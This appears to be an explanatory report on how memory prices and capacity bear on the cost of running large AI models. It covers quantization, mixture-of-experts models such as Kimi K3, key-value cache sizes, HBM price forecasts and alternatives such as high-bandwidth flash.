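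These scores come from one fairly old model and mostly short questions. Small errors may matter more when a model writes thousands of words of reasoning before answering. However, developers can get better results at low precision by applying the rounding during training, so that the model learns to compensate.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this for its largest model, Kimi K3. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes another large Chinese model that stores most of its parameters in 4 bits and most of the rest in 8. Developers therefore consider 4 bits good enough for important products, but those products have little left to gain from using fewer bits. Going from 4 bits to 2 would at most halve the memory cost per parameter again, the same saving as 4.3 years of price falls at 15% a year, and the Mixtral results suggest that quality would fall considerably.

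Lower precision saves memory, but it can also slow a model down on older hardware. The AMD chips in the DeepSeek study have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so they have to unpack the numbers each time they use them, which takes extra computing time.

### Kimi K3 and the parameters that sit idle

Cost per parameter does not show how much a model uses each parameter. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most parameters belong to separate sub-networks called experts, and it selects 16 of 896 experts for each token.

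At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's parameters take up 1,400 GB, and probably about 6% more because the number format also stores a scale factor for every 32 parameters. Storing 1,400 GB in HBM would cost about $18,700 at the 2026 average price and $33,600 to $61,600 at the HBM4 prices forecast for 2027. For each token, the chips need only about 52 GB of the parameters, or 3.7%. Kimi K3 therefore needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 104 billion parameters, but 27 times as much memory.

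*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a smaller example. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, occupied about 70 GB, while a conventional Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters occupied about 17 GB and was 2.8 times as fast. The larger model scored 93.75% on 256 school mathematics problems and the smaller one 92.58%, a difference of three problems. The test may have been too easy to show the larger model's benefits, and the two models were not trained to be compared. Still, the result shows that having few active parameters does not guarantee low memory use or high speed.

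For a single user, idle experts could often stay in slower, cheaper memory, but a company that serves many users at once soon needs nearly all of them. If each of 128 tokens is routed at random to 16 of the 896 experts, the chance that a particular expert receives none of them is (1 − 16/896)¹²⁸, or about 10%, so about 90% of the experts are in use at the same time. Real routing isn't random, so some experts may be idle for longer than this suggests.

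### Long conversations and shared copies

A model also needs memory for the conversation itself. To avoid recalculating everything for each new token, it saves intermediate results, called keys and values, for all the previous ones. Patel and Singh give the size of this key-value cache at 16 bits as

cache size in bytes = 2 × L × h × d × n × 2

where L is the number of layers in the model, h the number of sets of keys and values per layer, d the length of each key or value, and n the number of tokens. The first 2 is there because the model saves both keys and values, and the last because each number takes two bytes.

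GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take 350 GB at 16 bits each. A conversation of 128,000 tokens would need another 618 GB for its attention keys and values, although GPT-3 could not handle one that long. Later models reduce this by sharing keys and values within each layer. Llama 3 70B needs 140 GB for its parameters and 42.9 GB for a conversation of the same length, so four such conversations take more memory than the parameters. If the parameters are compressed to 4 bits each, they take 35 GB, which is less than a single conversation. Compressing only the parameters therefore saves a smaller share of total memory as conversations get longer.

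Developers have also found ways to shrink the cache. In 69 of its 93 layers, Kimi K3 uses what SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* describes as linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. The other 24 use a type of compressed cache that is about a tenth of the usual size, according to Patel and Singh. In a test in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a model with a similar mixture of layers fitted 3.8 times as many tokens into the same memory as a model with ordinary attention. However, it read prompts only 19% to 38% as fast, and the models also differed in other ways.

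All users of a copy of a model share its parameters, although each conversation needs its own cache. Spread over four years, the $18,700 of memory for one copy of Kimi K3's parameters costs 53 cents an hour. If the copy produces 1,000 tokens a second across all users, that comes to 15 cents per million tokens. At 10,000 tokens a second, it comes to 1.5 cents. Better software or more users can therefore make each query much cheaper even if memory prices do not change.

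### Memory's share of AI spending

In 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that HBM made up at least 50% of the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's H100 accelerator and at least 60% for its successor, Blackwell. HBM's share of the price customers pay is much smaller. If HBM prices rise by 122% in 2027, as TrendForce expects, and nothing else changes, a 60% share of manufacturing cost would become 77% (0.6 × 2.22 ÷ (0.6 × 2.22 + 0.4)).

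DRAM is also a major cost in ordinary servers, accounting for more than half of the total in reports from Microsoft Azure and Meta cited by Shim and colleagues.

The broadest estimate is TrendForce's, cited earlier, which puts DRAM and NAND flash at 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Their spending on memory would rise 2.2-fold between those years. The estimate includes memory and storage for ordinary servers, so it doesn't measure the share of AI spending that goes to holding model parameters.

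Much of the increase in spending would go to higher prices. The midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly ranges imply that the average contract price of ordinary DRAM will be about 45% higher in 2027 than in 2026. If all memory prices rose by that much, 2.2 times the spending would buy about 50% more memory. If they all rose as much as HBM prices, the companies would get no more memory than in 2026. The actual amount also depends on the price of flash.

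According to Counterpoint figures reported by TechRadar, buyers spent 4.7 times as much on DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%. The DRAM shipped that quarter could therefore hold only about 4% more parameters at the same precision.

Sean reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October 2026, mainly because of multi-year memory purchases.

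### Whether memory will limit the size of models

The manufacturing cost per bit of memory is still falling, as described earlier, but a decline of 7% a year is too slow to offset the cost of much growth in model size. Shim et al. and Li et al. believe that the cost per bit has stopped falling, and therefore expect memory to hold back computing for a long time.

Chip designers are already economising, for example by using 8-die HBM stacks instead of 12-die ones. According to TrendForce, the shorter stacks lower the cost of each chip but cost 10% to 20% more per gigabyte (reported in 박 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). With eight stacks per processor and 3 GB per die, Kimi K3's parameters fill the memory of 4.9 Nvidia Rubin processors with 12-die stacks, or 7.3 with 8-die stacks.

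Larger models still have advantages. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Pro version, with 1.6 trillion parameters, did much better on knowledge questions than the Flash version, with 284 billion, and attributes this to larger models' ability to retain more of what they learn in training.

But developers can get the same performance from fewer parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer model with 552 billion parameters that matches the 1.6-trillion-parameter one in the company's own tests, including tests of knowledge, and has a much smaller cache. At equal precision, its parameters need 2.9 times less memory. Memory prices falling 15% a year would take 6.6 years to reduce the cost by as much. The 552 billion figure covers only the model's "backbone", so the saving is smaller if the model has many parameters outside it. A company could also use such an improvement to build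 a better model of the original size, which would save no memory.

A model's parameters don't change while it is in use, so cheaper kinds of memory could hold them. Ma and Patterson propose high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM dies. One stack would hold 512 GB, versus 48 GB for the HBM4 stack they compare it with, and both would transfer 1,638 GB per second. The key-value cache would have to stay in DRAM because frequent rewriting wears out flash.

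Kimi K3 would fit in three stacks of high-bandwidth flash instead of 30 of HBM4, but with a tenth of the bandwidth. At 52 GB read per token, the three flash stacks could produce at most about 94 tokens a second for a single user (3 × 1,638 GB/s ÷ 52 GB), while the 30 HBM4 stacks could produce about 945. High-bandwidth flash would therefore help most where capacity, rather than speed, is the limit. Ma and Patterson present it as a research direction and give no price.

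Li et al. and Shim et al. suggest another class of memory, long-term RAM, which would be cheaper and denser than DRAM but slower to write and limited in how many times it can be rewritten. They name storing model parameters as a suitable use. Shim et al.'s prototype uses a 256-megabyte flash chip to test how an operating system could manage such memory, so it provides little evidence about the cost at the scale of an AI data centre. Intel has discontinued Optane, the only memory of this class ever sold as a standard module.

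Past growth in models owed little to cheaper memory. Patel and Singh write that the largest models grew more than a thousandfold in about five years. Over five years, a dollar buys 7.4 times as much memory if prices fall by 33% a year and 2.3 times as much if they fall by 15%. Even at the old rate of 33%, most of that growth would have required developers to spend more on memory. More recently, lower precision has offset much of the memory needed for additional parameters. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but stores them at 4 bits instead of 16, so they take only four times as much memory.

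Even at the highest price forecast for 2027, one copy of Kimi K3 needs $61,600 of HBM, and standard training of a trillion-parameter model needs about $700,000, which are small sums for companies that invest billions of dollars a year. Costs become large when a company runs thousands of copies and keeps long conversations in memory for millions of users. Expensive memory is therefore more likely to limit how widely companies offer their largest models, and how long conversations can be, than how large a model they can build.

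Memory prices limit model size more directly for people who want to run a model themselves. Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it locally. Holding the model takes three 512 GB sets of server memory, which would have cost $12,600 before the surge and about $71,400 in September 2026 at the retail prices Burke and colleagues found.
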